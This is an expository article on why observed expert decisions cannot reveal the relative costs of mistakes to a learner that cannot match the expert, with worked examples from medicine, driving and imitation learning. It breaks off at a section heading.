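# Why observed decisions and expert demonstrations cannot reveal the costs of different mistakes to a learner

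## What does a learner need to know about mistakes?

Many machine learning systems learn to make decisions from records of decisions people have made, such as what shoppers bought at a given price, how a person moved when showing a robot how to do a task, or how annotators labeled photographs. Economists call such choices revealed preferences, and roboticists usually call them demonstrations. The records contain the situation and the choice, but usually nothing about how much the choice mattered. Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021) argued in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* that these records are not enough for a learner that cannot match the expert everywhere, because it has to get some cases wrong and the records do not show which errors do little harm.

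### Cases, rules and utilities

A *case*, written $x$, is one situation that calls for a decision, such as a photograph of a roadside object or a patient with chest pain. A *decision*, written $y$, is one option from a short list. Most of the theory deals with two options, 0 and 1, such as "do not treat" and "treat". A *decision rule* $f$ is a function that assigns a decision to every case, including cases nobody has seen yet. The learner must pick its rule from an *allowed class* $\mathcal{F}$, which might contain every rule that uses only a patient's blood pressure and heart rate, or every rule that separates the two kinds of case with a straight line.

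The *utility* $u^*(x,y)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good decision $y$ is in case $x$. The asterisk marks it as the true utility, which the learner does not know. Bhatia and colleagues allow it to be any bounded function at all. They do assume that utilities add up across cases, so that the worth of a rule is its average utility over cases in the proportions in which they arise:

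$$U(f;u^*) = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,u^*(x,f(x))\,].$$

The *excess risk* of a rule is the best average utility that any rule in the allowed class achieves, minus the average utility that this rule achieves:

$$\text{excess risk of } f = \max_{g\in\mathcal{F}} U(g;u^*) - U(f;u^*).$$

Excess risk is measured against the best rule in the class, which may do much worse than the expert. A rule with zero excess risk can still make many mistakes, as long as no other rule in the class does better.

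What a single mistake costs is the *utility gap*. If $y_x$ is the better of two decisions in case $x$ and $\bar{y}_x$ the worse, then

$$u_{\mathrm{gap}}(x) = u^*(x,y_x) - u^*(x,\bar{y}_x).$$

A rule's average utility equals what an expert who always chose the better decision would get, less the gaps in the cases that the rule gets wrong:

$$U(f;u^*) = \mathbb{E}_x[u^*(x,y_x)] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[u_{\mathrm{gap}}(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y_x\}\big],$$

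where the symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ stands for 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The first term is the same for every rule. The best rule in the class is therefore the one whose mistakes have the smallest gaps in total, and if someone doubled every gap the same rule would still win. So the learner can do without the absolute scale of utility. It does need to know how large the gap in one case is compared with the gap in another, at least where allowed rules differ in the cases they get wrong.

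### Counting mistakes and weighing them

Ordinary classification assigns every mistake the same loss of 1, a convention known as the 0-1 loss, so the best rule is the one with the lowest error rate. In the terms above, this sets every utility gap to 1.

In an example from Bhatia and colleagues, a car that misreads a stop sign is far more dangerous than one that misreads a roadside postbox. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of 100 photographs includes one stop sign and one postbox. Rule A gets only the stop sign wrong and rule B gets only the postbox wrong, so both have an error rate of 1%. If a correct reading has utility 1, a misread postbox 0.95 and a misread stop sign 0, rule A averages 0.99 and rule B averages 0.9995. If the allowed class contains just these two rules, B has zero excess risk and A has an excess risk of 0.0095. If more of the photographs showed postboxes, a rule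 that misread nineteen of them and nothing else would still do slightly better than a rule that misread only the stop sign, despite an error rate nineteen times as high.

### From a table of costs to one number

In many problems, one can reasonably assume that the cost of a mistake depends only on its type. A yes-or-no decision allows two types of mistake. A false positive is acting when one should not have, and a false negative is failing to act when one should have. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The case $x$ is the patient's medical record and test results. The correct answer $Y$ is 1 if the patient is having a heart attack and 0 if not. The doctor's decision $\hat{Y}$ is 1 for treatment and 0 for none. The doctor sees $x$ but not $Y$,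 so $\hat{Y}$ and $Y$ can differ even when the doctor reasons perfectly.

Two decisions and two possible truths make a table of four costs. The numbers below are illustrative and the unit is arbitrary.

| | No heart attack ($Y=0$) | Heart attack ($Y=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat ($\hat{Y}=0$) | $C_{00}=0$ | $C_{01}=28$ |
| Treat ($\hat{Y}=1$) | $C_{10}=2$ | $C_{11}=10$ |

The entry of 10 reflects the harm a heart attack does even when the doctor treats it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, requires that in each column the wrong decision have a higher cost than the right one. If treating healthy patients had a lower cost than leaving them alone, for instance, the best policy would be to treat everybody, and there would be nothing to learn.

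The table shrinks to a single number in two steps. First, subtract from each column the cost of its correct decision, because no choice by the doctor can avoid that part. What remains is an extra cost of 2 for a needless treatment and 18 for a missed heart attack. Then divide both by their sum, 20, which gives 0.1 and 0.9. In general the *cost parameter* is

$$c = \frac{C_{10}-C_{00}}{(C_{10}-C_{00})+(C_{01}-C_{11})},$$

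with $c$ the cost of a false positive and $1-c$ the cost of a false negative. Laidlaw and Russell prove that nothing relevant to the choice of rule goes missing on the way. For every decision rule, the expected cost under the original table equals a constant times the expected cost under the reduced one, plus a second constant. The multiplier is the sum of the two extra costs (20 here), and the added term is the average unavoidable cost, so the two tables rank all rules in the same order. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) adopts the same scaling under the letter $\alpha$ and notes that $\alpha=0.5$ gives back ordinary classification.

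An error that Elkan found in the cost table published with a well-known set of German loan applications illustrates how little of the table matters for decisions. The table puts the cost of refusing a customer who would default at 0, refusing one who would repay at 1, approving a defaulter at 5 and approving a good customer at 0. Elkan objected that no money changes hands when the bank refuses an applicant, so the two refusals must have equal costs. A coherent version would enter 0 for both refusals, 5 for the bad loan and −1 for the good one. This changes the bank's total costs. But the difference between the costs of approving and refusing is still 5 for a defaulter and 1 for a good customer, so the bank should approve exactly the same people.

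### When to act

Let $q(x)$ be the *posterior probability*, the probability that the correct answer is 1 given everything known about case $x$. If the doctor treats, the treatment is needless with probability $1-q(x)$, so the expected cost is $c(1-q(x))$. If the doctor does not treat, a heart attack goes untreated with probability $q(x)$, at an expected cost of $(1-c)q(x)$. Treatment is at least as good when

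$$c(1-q(x)) \le (1-c)\,q(x).$$

Multiplying out gives $c - c\,q(x) \le q(x) - c\,q(x)$. The $c\,q(x)$ terms cancel, so the rule is to act if $q(x)$ is at least $c$.

In machine learning, the usual source for this threshold is Elkan's paper, which set out the theory of learning with unequal costs. When correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold is the false-positive cost divided by the sum of the false-positive and false-negative costs, as in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020). Laidlaw and Russell call the rule well known, and the idea predates Elkan's paper. In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived probability thresholds for choosing whether to withhold treatment, test further or treat at once.

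Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a heart attack. That is a fairly high risk for someone who arrives at an emergency department with acute chest pain. *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* reports that fewer than 10% of these patients turn out to have acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. With $c=0.1$, a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as a needless treatment. Treating has an expected cost of $0.1\times0.8=0.08$, and not treating has an expected cost of $0.9\times0.2=0.18$, so the doctor should treat even though the patient is probably not having a heart attack. If the two mistakes are equally costly, $c=0.5$, the same medical evidence gives an expected cost of 0.40 for treating and 0.10 for not treating, so the doctor should not treat.

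The utility gap is the difference between the two expected costs. Under a fixed cost table, the gap in case $x$ is $|q(x)-c|$, which for the patient above is 0.10 when $c=0.1$ and 0.30 when $c=0.5$. Some mistakes are much worse than others even when one number describes all the costs. At $c=0.1$, a patient with a 90% risk has a gap of 0.80, eight times that of the patient at 20%, while for a patient at exactly 10% both decisions have the same expected cost. A "mistake" here means a decision with the higher expected cost given the evidence. At $c=0.1$, treating the patient at 20% is not a mistake, even if the chest pain turns out to be harmless.

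A single $c$ is not enough when the stakes vary from case to case. Elkan's example is a bank that screens credit card transactions. The bank gains 20 dollars by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses 20 dollars by refusing a legitimate one. It earns 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate transaction and loses the whole amount by approving a fraudulent one. On these figures, the bank should refuse a 10-dollar purchase only if the chance of fraud is above about 40%, but should refuse a 1,000-dollar purchase if the chance is above about 4%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* suggests giving each record its own threshold, which requires knowing the costs for each record. The general utility $u^*(x,y)$ covers such problems, as well as those in which no formula links the stakes to anything in the record.

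### Decisions, outcomes and statements of cost

A hospital archive might record three different things about the patient at 20% risk: an expert's decision (the doctor treated), an outcome (later tests confirmed or ruled out a heart attack) and a statement of cost (the hospital regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as a needless treatment). These are easy to confuse, partly because machine learning uses the word "label" for both decisions and outcomes. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* uses separate letters for the two, $Y$ for whether the patient has the disease and $D$ for whether the clinician decides to treat.

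Given records of enough similar patients, a learner can estimate $q(x)$ by counting how many had heart attacks. The count is the same whether a missed heart attack is twice or fifty times as bad as a needless treatment, so $c$ has to come from somewhere else. Once $c$ is known, the threshold rule determines every decision. Elkan advised training on the data as they stand, getting good probability estimates, and only then applying the costs. A standard algorithm designed to maximize accuracy in effect uses a threshold of 0.5. In the doctor's case, it would send home every patient with a risk between 10% and 50%, all of whom should be treated under the stated costs. Elkan also proved that one can build the costs into the training data by changing the proportion of negative examples. For example, keeping a ninth of the patients without heart attacks moves the effective threshold from 0.5 to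 0.1. He thought changing the proportion had little effect on several standard methods, and calculating the right fraction requires knowing $c$ anyway.

The relative cost of two mistakes can be stated as a ratio or a probability threshold, since each converts into the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the case of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. At a threshold $p$, one false negative counts as much as $(1-p)/p$ false positives. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a cardiology study, relies on the same conversion and reports the consequences at thresholds from 5% to 30%. One missed referral counts as much as nineteen unnecessary ones at the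 5% threshold, and a little over two at 30%.

Most emergency physicians consider a miss rate below 1% acceptable, according to *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*. This figure cannot be converted into a value of $c$ without further information, because the miss rate depends on both $c$ and how well the available tests separate sick patients from healthy ones. Two doctors with the same $c$ but different equipment would miss different shares of heart attacks.

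An expert's decision depends on both the evidence and the costs of mistakes. Doctors with $c=0.01$, $c=0.1$ and $c=0.19$ would all treat a patient at 20% risk, so their records for this patient would be identical even though they disagree widely about how bad a missed heart attack is.

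## Why do an expert's best choices leave the costs undetermined, and when does it matter?

In the setting Bhatia and colleagues study, even a complete list of the best decision in every possible case is compatible with every pattern of costs. They do not assume that a single cost parameter governs all of a doctor's decisions. If one did, records of many patients at different levels of risk would narrow down its value.

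### Different utilities, identical records

With two options, an expert who knows the utilities picks 1 when the difference

$$\Delta(x) = u^*(x,1) - u^*(x,0)$$

is positive, and 0 when it is negative. (In an exact tie neither decision is a mistake, so ties make no difference here.) The utility gap is the size of this difference, $|\Delta(x)|$, but the expert's choice depends only on its sign.

Now take a second utility function $u'$ that favors the same decision as $u^*$ in every case, but by different amounts. An expert who maximizes $u'$ makes exactly the same choices. Suppose the learner receives $n$ independent records, and that case $x$ turns up with probability $\mathcal{D}(x)$. The probability of a particular set of records is

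$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{D}(x_i)\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y_i = y_{x_i}\},$$

where $y_{x_i}$ is the better decision in case $x_i$. The utilities enter this formula only through $y_{x_i}$, which is the same for $u^*$ and $u'$. Every possible dataset therefore has the same probability under both.

A learning algorithm turns a dataset into a rule, possibly using random numbers. Because each dataset has the same probability under $u^*$ and $u'$, so does each rule the algorithm might produce. This holds for every $n$, so more records don't help distinguish $u^*$ from $u'$. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts out thinking $u^*$ twice as likely as $u'$ should still think so after a billion records. Statisticians say that the gaps are not *identifiable*. The result is *information-theoretic*, which means that it follows from what the data contain and holds even for a learner with unlimited computing power.

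Every pattern of positive utility gaps between the better and worse decisions fits the same records. If the better decision in case $x$ has utility $g(x)$ and the worse one has utility 0, the expert makes the same choices for any function $g$ with values above 0 and no higher than 1. With more than two options, the records also omit how the rejected options rank. A shopper who picks apples over pears and plums shows that apples are best, but not whether pears or plums come second.

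Occasional slips by the expert do not reveal the costs of mistakes if the slips are equally likely everywhere. If the expert picks the worse decision 5% of the time in every case, each recorded decision has a probability of 0.95 or 0.05, depending only on whether it is the better one. But if the expert slips less often when more is at stake, the frequency of slips carries information about how much worse the wrong decision is.

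### A loss that more data cannot remove

Not knowing the costs doesn't matter if one rule is best under all the utilities that fit the records, but there may be no such rule when the learner cannot match the expert.

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, point out that self-driving cars often perceive the road differently from human drivers, who can read hand gestures at an intersection. Suppose an officer waves cars on half of the time and holds them back the other half, and a human driver always obeys. A learner whose cameras cannot make out the gesture has only two rules to choose from, "always go" and "always stop", and each rule is right in only one of the two situations. Suppose also that the gap is 1 for one mistake and $e$ for the other, where $0 < e < 1$. The records do not show which mistake has which gap.

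| Gap for going when held back | Gap for stopping when waved on | Average loss of "always go" | Average loss of "always stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $e$ | $1/2$ | $e/2$ |
| $e$ | $1$ | $e/2$ | $1/2$ |

In each row, the worse rule's risk is $(1-e)/2$ higher than the better rule's, so a learner that always chooses the same rule has this excess risk in one of the two rows.

Choosing at random can lower the worst-case excess risk. Let $p$ be the probability that the algorithm ends up with "always go". It may depend on the number of records and the details of the algorithm, but it is the same in both rows because the records are equally probable in both. The expected excess risk is $p(1-e)/2$ in the first row and $(1-p)(1-e)/2$ in the second. Since either $p$ or $1-p$ is at least one half, the larger of the two risks is at least $(1-e)/4$, and a fair coin achieves this bound. With $e=0.1$,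 the worst-case excess risk is 0.45 for a fixed choice and 0.225 for a coin toss, however many records the learner has.

Most people would say that driving into cross traffic is worse than stopping needlessly. They know this from their experience of cars and roads, but a log of who went and who stopped doesn't include that information. A designer could tell the learner which mistake is worse, and in this example that fact alone would reduce the excess risk to zero.

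Bhatia and colleagues assert in their introduction that, outside the realizable setting, a learner that sees only choices between two decisions in a single case will have excess risk above some constant, however many such choices it sees. The lower bound they prove covers questions about two or more cases at once, so the traffic example is useful as a short proof for single-case choices.

A learner with no other information can choose the rule that makes the fewest mistakes, and this works tolerably well if the gaps are known to be similar. Suppose every gap lies between some positive number $m$ and 1. The chosen rule's loss is at most its error rate, which is no higher than the best rule's error rate, and the best rule's loss is at least $m$ times its own error rate. So the chosen rule loses at most $1/m$ times as much as the best one. This penalty is mild if the gaps differ by at most a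 factor of two, but the guarantee is close to worthless if they can differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Three clusters and a straight line

In the traffic example, the learner lacks a sensor. A figure in Bhatia and colleagues illustrates the same problem for a learner that sees everything relevant but can only use simple rules. The figure shows three equally large clusters of cases and two linear rules, each separating the two decisions with a straight line. Both rules get a third of the cases wrong, so ordinary classification does not favor either. They differ in utility because they get different cases wrong.

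Suppose the clusters lie in a row, and the expert chooses 1 in the left cluster, 0 in the middle one and 1 in the right one. A linear rule in one dimension has a single cut-off, so its decisions can change at most once from left to right, and a learner using such a rule must get at least one cluster wrong. With invented gaps of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 from left to right, the candidates compare as follows.

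| Rule | Cluster it gets wrong | Error rate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the left, 0 elsewhere | Right | 1/3 | 0.033 |
| 1 everywhere | Middle | 1/3 | 0.167 |
| 1 on the right, 0 elsewhere | Left | 1/3 | 0.300 |

Swapping the gaps on the left and right would swap the best and worst rules in the table without changing the expert's decisions. A learner with unlimited data would know the boundaries of all three clusters and the right decision in each, but would still have no grounds for choosing among the three rules.

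### How errors in the estimated gaps affect the result

Suppose that the learner has some other source of information about costs, and uses it to estimate the gap in each recorded case. It then picks the allowed rule $\hat f$ with the lowest estimated loss on those cases. Let $f^*$ be the best allowed rule under the true utilities. In their Theorem 2, Bhatia and colleagues bound the excess risk by a sum of the form

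$$\text{excess risk of } \hat f \;\le\; \text{sampling term} + \varepsilon\, r,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated gaps and $r$ is the rate at which $\hat f$ and $f^*$ disagree.

The sampling term arises because the recorded cases are only a sample of the cases that will come up, and it shrinks as the number of records grows. With 1,000 allowed rules and 10,000 records, a standard calculation puts it below 0.05 with 95% confidence, and with a million records below 0.005. It would remain even if the learner knew every recorded gap exactly.

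The second term comes from comparing the two rules on the recorded cases. The learner chose $\hat f$, so its estimated loss is no higher than that of $f^*$. If its true loss is higher, errors in the estimates must account for the whole difference. Where the two rules make the same decision, they are both right or both wrong, so the gap cancels out and an error in its estimate has no effect. The rules differ in a share $r$ of cases, and each of these can contribute at most $\varepsilon$. For example, if every estimate is accurate to within 0.1 and the two rules differ in a fifth of cases, bad estimates add at most 0.02 to the learner's loss.

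The bound is exact in the traffic example. A learner that doesn't know which mistake is worse can do no better than guess $(1+e)/2$ for both gaps, which is off by $(1-e)/2$ each time. The two rules differ in every case, so $r=1$. With unlimited records the sampling term is zero, so the bound is $(1-e)/2$, which equals the worst-case excess risk of a fixed choice.

The learner needs to estimate how much is at stake only in the recorded cases, not in new ones. Bhatia and colleagues describe this as surprising, since they put no structure on the utility function and a finite sample cannot determine such a function outside those cases. The decision rule does have to generalize to new cases, and it does so because the class of allowed rules is limited.

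Proposition 1 in the same paper replaces the disagreement between $\hat f$ and $f^*$ with the rate at which $f^*$ disagrees with the expert. The second term is then small whenever $f^*$, the best allowed rule, almost always agrees with the expert. This version requires every estimated gap to be at least as large as the true gap, which holds for the algorithm that Bhatia and colleagues propose. Without this requirement, it can fail badly. Suppose that 99 cases in 100 have a true gap of 0.05 and the learner estimates all of these gaps as zero. A rule that gets all 99 wrong then has no estimated loss on them, even if another rule gets them all right.

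### When the learner can match the expert

If some allowed rule makes the expert's decision in every case, it loses nothing under any utility function, because it makes no mistakes. The learner then does not need to know the gaps. It can set every estimated gap to 1, which amounts to ordinary classification, and find a rule with no mistakes on the recorded cases. That rule agrees with $f^*$ on all of them, so the second term of the bound disappears.

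The same exception applies when a demonstration is a long sequence of actions or words. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study learners that imitate an expert by predicting each step from the steps before it. Language models train in this way on text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and roboticists call the same method behavior cloning. If the expert belongs to the learner's class, then for any measure of quality $r$ with values between 0 and 1,

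$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - D_H,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. An earlier result that Rohatgi and colleagues cite shows that $D_H^2$ is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. With 1,000 policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the learner falls short of the expert by at most about 0.045. This holds whether $r$ stands for the correctness of a proof or the coherence of a text, and the learner does not need to know which. The length of the sequence does not enter the bound.

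With a finite number of records, a realizable learner still makes some mistakes, and it has no way to confine them to the cases where they do the least harm. In the simple setting with 1,000 rules and 10,000 records, a rule that matches every record errs on fewer than 0.1% of all cases, again with 95% confidence, so its excess risk is below 0.001. But suppose 0.1% of cases are emergencies with a gap of 1, and the rest are routine with a gap of 0.001. Getting every emergency wrong then adds about as much to the excess risk as getting every routine case wrong. An emergency that arises once in 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 records, and the records give the learner no reason to look for examples of it. More data eventually fixes this in the realizable case, but a learner that knew the gaps could collect the important examples first.

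If one of the rules the learner is allowed to use nearly matches the expert, choosing that rule loses little average utility. A rule that errs on 1% of cases loses at most 0.01 relative to the expert, whatever the utility gaps are. Not knowing the costs matters most when every allowed rule errs on many cases, the stakes vary a lot between cases, and the rules err on different cases.

### What puts the expert out of the learner's reach

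Espinosa-Dice and colleagues attribute a learner's shortfall relative to the expert to imperfect search among the allowed policies, too few demonstrations, and misspecification, which means that the allowed policies don't include the expert's. Better algorithms or more computation can improve the search, and more demonstrations can reduce the error from a small sample. Neither removes the error from misspecification while the set of allowed policies stays the same. Much of the theory of imitation learning has assumed that this error doesn't exist. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that the learner's allowed policies include the policy of human annotators who give feedback on the learner's actions.

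The model may be too limited to represent what the expert does, like the single cut-off among three clusters. Rohatgi and colleagues give the examples of a language model with limited capacity that must fit all the text on the internet, and a small model that learns from a much more powerful one. The limit can also be physical, since a humanoid robot's body differs from a human's and cannot reproduce every human movement. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues note that a robot may be unable to reproduce even demonstrations recorded on another robot of the same make and model, because wear and small manufacturing defects change how each machine moves.

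Experts often know things that the learner does not. A doctor may notice that a patient looks gray and sweaty when the electronic record contains only blood pressure and test results. Robotics researchers create such a difference on purpose. They train a "teacher" policy in simulation with exact information about the surroundings, then train a "student" to imitate it using only the real robot's sensors. *RAIL* (2026) calls the result an "irreducible imitation gap", since no policy that sees only the student's observations can always match the teacher. RAIL avoids the gap by restricting the teacher during training to information that the student can also recover. This is possible when the teacher is a program being trained, but nobody can restrict what a doctor noticed when making past decisions. RAIL's teacher also learns by reinforcement learning from a reward that someone has already specified,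 and that reward supplies information about costs.

A quota may prevent a learner from copying an expert's decisions, even if the learner can predict them perfectly. Suppose a specialist's records mark 50 patients a week as needing intensive care, but the hospital that uses the learned rule has only 30 beds. Any rule that fills the beds from this group turns away 20 patients whom the specialist would have admitted. All such rules make the same number of mistakes, so counting mistakes doesn't help choose between them, and neither do the records, because all 50 patients are marked "admit". If the specialist had worked under the same quota, the records would show which patients got the beds. Such choices compare several cases at once, so they give some information about the relative costs of different mistakes.

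Finally, the population may change. Suppose a rule with a single heart-rate cut-off matches a doctor's decisions perfectly for adults. Young children have faster resting heart rates, so once the clinic begins to admit them, no single cut-off suits both groups. The old cut-off raises alarms about healthy children, and a higher one misses sick adults. The best cut-off now depends on how bad each mistake is, which didn't matter while all the patients were adults. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) examines a related change, in which the learner's actions have different effects in a new environment. It scores each policy by the probability that it departs from the expert at any point, using the higher of the probabilities for the two environments. All departures count equally in this score, however bad they are.

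### Is the closest copy good enough?

When a learner cannot match the expert, the most faithful copy it can manage is not necessarily the most useful rule. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that is learning to dunk a basketball but cannot jump as high as a person. Its faithful imitation of a dunk would end below the rim and fail to score. Ideally, the robot would learn another shot, such as a layup, which can score even though many of its movements differ from those of a dunk.

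Some theorems promise good imitation under misspecification and so may appear to contradict the limit. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues present an algorithm, called STILE, that compares all pairs of allowed policies and needs to know how actions affect the environment. They prove that its shortfall relative to the expert is at most

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\|d^{\pi}-d^{\pi_E}\|_1$$

plus a sampling error. The norm measures how different the allowed policy $\pi$ and the expert $\pi_E$ are in the situations they reach and the actions they take there, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The bound is useful if some allowed policy behaves almost exactly like the expert. In the traffic example, which has only one step, $\gamma$ is 0 and the distance is 1 for both rules. The bound then allows a shortfall of 3 on a scale where the most anyone can lose is 1. The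 theorem is correct, but it does not tell the learner whether to go or stop.

Rohatgi and colleagues find that misspecification, where no allowed model matches the expert exactly, does more damage in long sequences. Even if the best allowed model is within a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$ of the expert, ordinary next-token prediction can produce a model at a squared distance on the order of $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the length of the sequence. Leaving constants aside, a squared distance of 0.001 could become something like 0.5 after 500 steps. The data contain enough information to avoid this growth, but the method they give for doing so takes an impractical amount of computation. They also prove that no objective that adds up a loss for each step can avoid growth proportional to $H$. These results concern how close the learner can get to the expert's distribution. Choosing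 the policy whose errors do the least harm, among those at a given distance, still requires knowing the costs.

In sequential tasks, the costs an expert could state may not be the ones the learner needs, because they assume that the expert will carry on afterwards. A learner that can move a peg close to a hole but cannot insert it gains little from knowing how valuable that position is to someone who can. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound, also presented in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, for learners that can ask what total reward would follow if the expert took over after a given action. A task of $H$ steps can have as many as $2^H$ allowed policies, and in the worst case the learner needs a number of questions proportional to the number of policies to get within 1/4 of the best result. At 30 steps, that is on the order of a billion questions. The same goes for experiments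 in a simulator. In the construction, the allowed class contains a policy exactly as good as the expert, but the learner cannot find it efficiently.

A more hopeful result applies to tasks with many equally good answers. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, observe that a math question can have millions of valid solutions, and that a learner needs to write only one. They assume that the function that scores answers belongs to a known list $\mathcal{R}$, and do not restrict how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. The usual method, which trains a model to give the demonstrations the highest possible probability, can fail under this assumption. If the demonstrator is always right, their algorithm succeeds after a number of demonstrations that grows with $\log|\mathcal{R}|$, however many correct answers each question has.

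So a learner can fail to reproduce the expert's choices without losing utility. When two answers have equal utility, it can give either one, whatever the expert chose. The guarantee depends on the list $\mathcal{R}$, which is knowledge about utilities that the learner has before it sees any demonstration. The learner can also output any policy, so no restriction on its policies forces it to get some questions wrong.

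### Can a large enough model copy the expert everywhere?

Someone might reply that misspecification is a temporary problem. A bigger model can represent more rules, and a big enough one should include a rule that matches the expert in every case, so the costs would no longer matter.

The reply works best when the limitation is the size of the model. In the row of three clusters, a model allowed a second cut-off can reproduce the expert's decisions exactly, so the three gaps no longer matter. Experiments on distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, also show that relative size matters. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), larger teachers were harder for students of a fixed size to match in every case, and beyond a certain point a better teacher made the student worse. Students larger than their teachers could outperform them with enough computation. This evidence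 somewhat supports the reply, because models grow from year to year and human experts do not. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) also questions how much the difference in capacity matters in practice for models that learn from the written-out reasoning of stronger models. It accepts earlier findings that the strongest teacher is not always the best one, but argues that common tests may not reflect how people use the resulting models.

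Missing information is a harder problem. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, consider a language model that acts as its own teacher. The teacher is given a math problem and a worked solution. The student is given only the problem and trains to match the teacher's predictions for each next token. Hossain and colleagues prove that the student can do no better than match the teacher's predictions averaged over all the solutions that might have been shown, given what the student can see. The remaining loss equals the conditional mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden solution, which measures how much the solution would help to predict the token. No update to the student removes this loss. At the intersection, the best student would go half the time and stop half the time whatever the gesture,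 even if it were a thousand times larger.

A student may learn nothing by imitating a teacher that always succeeds. A proof in *PAST* (2026) uses a task in which a student writes a string of $T$ bits and succeeds if they are all equal. The student starts by choosing each bit with a fair coin, so with $T=10$ it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher knows what the last bit of the student's attempt will be and recommends that bit at every position, so it would succeed every time by following its own advice. The student has not yet reached the last bit, so given what it can see, the recommendation is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It already chooses bits with those odds, so training to match the teacher changes nothing. The student could have succeeded every time by repeating its own first bit. Imitation does not lead it to do this, because the teacher demonstrates a particular bit value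 at each position, while the task rewards only agreement among the bits.

Scale did help in experiments by Hossain and colleagues. They took student attempts that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them off at various points, and had the model continue with and without the worked solution. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached the right answer in 77% of continuations with the solution and 37% without it, a difference of 40 percentage points. With 4 billion parameters, the figures were 67% and 50%, a difference of 17 points. On attempts that had originally ended in a correct answer, the difference was 4 points for the smaller model and 2 for the larger. This comparison covers just two fairly small models, but it is direct evidence that a more capable learner depends less on hidden information.

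How far this carries over depends on what is hidden. The solution to a math problem follows from the problem, so a stronger model is more likely to work it out unaided. A stronger model can sometimes do the same with a patient record, for instance by inferring from a combination of test results something the doctor saw at the bedside. But if the record contains no trace of it, or the camera did not capture the officer's hand, a larger network would not help because it would have nothing to infer from, though a better sensor would.

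A larger model also doesn't help when a hospital has too few beds. Even if the model correctly predicts the specialist's decision for all 50 patients, the hospital still has to turn away 20 of them, and the predictions can't help choose which 20 because they are the same for every patient. Some limits on model size are also practical constraints of this kind. If a car has to run its model on board and react within a fraction of a second, it helps little that a larger model in a data center could copy the driver better.

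Larger classes also require more data, at least in the worst case. Finite-sample guarantees weaken as the logarithm of the number of allowed rules grows. Joshi and colleagues suggest thinking of this logarithm as the number of parameters, since a network with $N$ parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can represent at most $2^{32N}$ functions. These bounds are often very pessimistic for real networks. Still, a class large enough to contain the expert also contains many rules that agree with the expert on every record and differ elsewhere, and which of those differences would have high costs cannot be determined from the records.

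## Do decisions made under uncertainty reveal the costs?

Decisions made under uncertainty can reveal the costs if the expert weighs the two kinds of mistake in the same way in every case and the learner knows how likely each answer was to be right. For example, a doctor might treat everyone above a certain risk of heart attack and nobody below it. That threshold depends on how bad the doctor thinks a missed heart attack is. *Inverse decision theory* is the method of inferring the costs from such decisions.

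The method comes from medicine, where people find it hard to put a value on health outcomes but make treatment decisions all the time. In *Inverse Decision Theory*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006) started from a given decision rule, characterized the losses that fit it, and applied this approach to cervical cancer screening. Laidlaw and Russell credit that article and a 2005 doctoral thesis by one of its co-authors, Kalatu Davies, with introducing the idea. In *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, Davies, Cox and colleagues used records that showed, for each patient, the result of a Pap smear, the result of a colposcopy (an examination of the cervix under magnification) and whether the patient had the disease.

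A few yes-or-no tests can produce only a few different levels of risk, so a record of decisions based on them narrows the costs only to a range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of disease is 1% after a negative smear, 10% after a positive smear and a negative colposcopy, and 60% when both are positive. Treating only the last group is optimal for any cost parameter $c$ between 0.1 and 0.6. A clinic that does so might consider missing the disease nine times as bad as a needless treatment, or only two-thirds as bad. Swartz, Cox and colleagues describe the method as a way to find bounds on relative costs in *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening*.

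### Working back from the switching point

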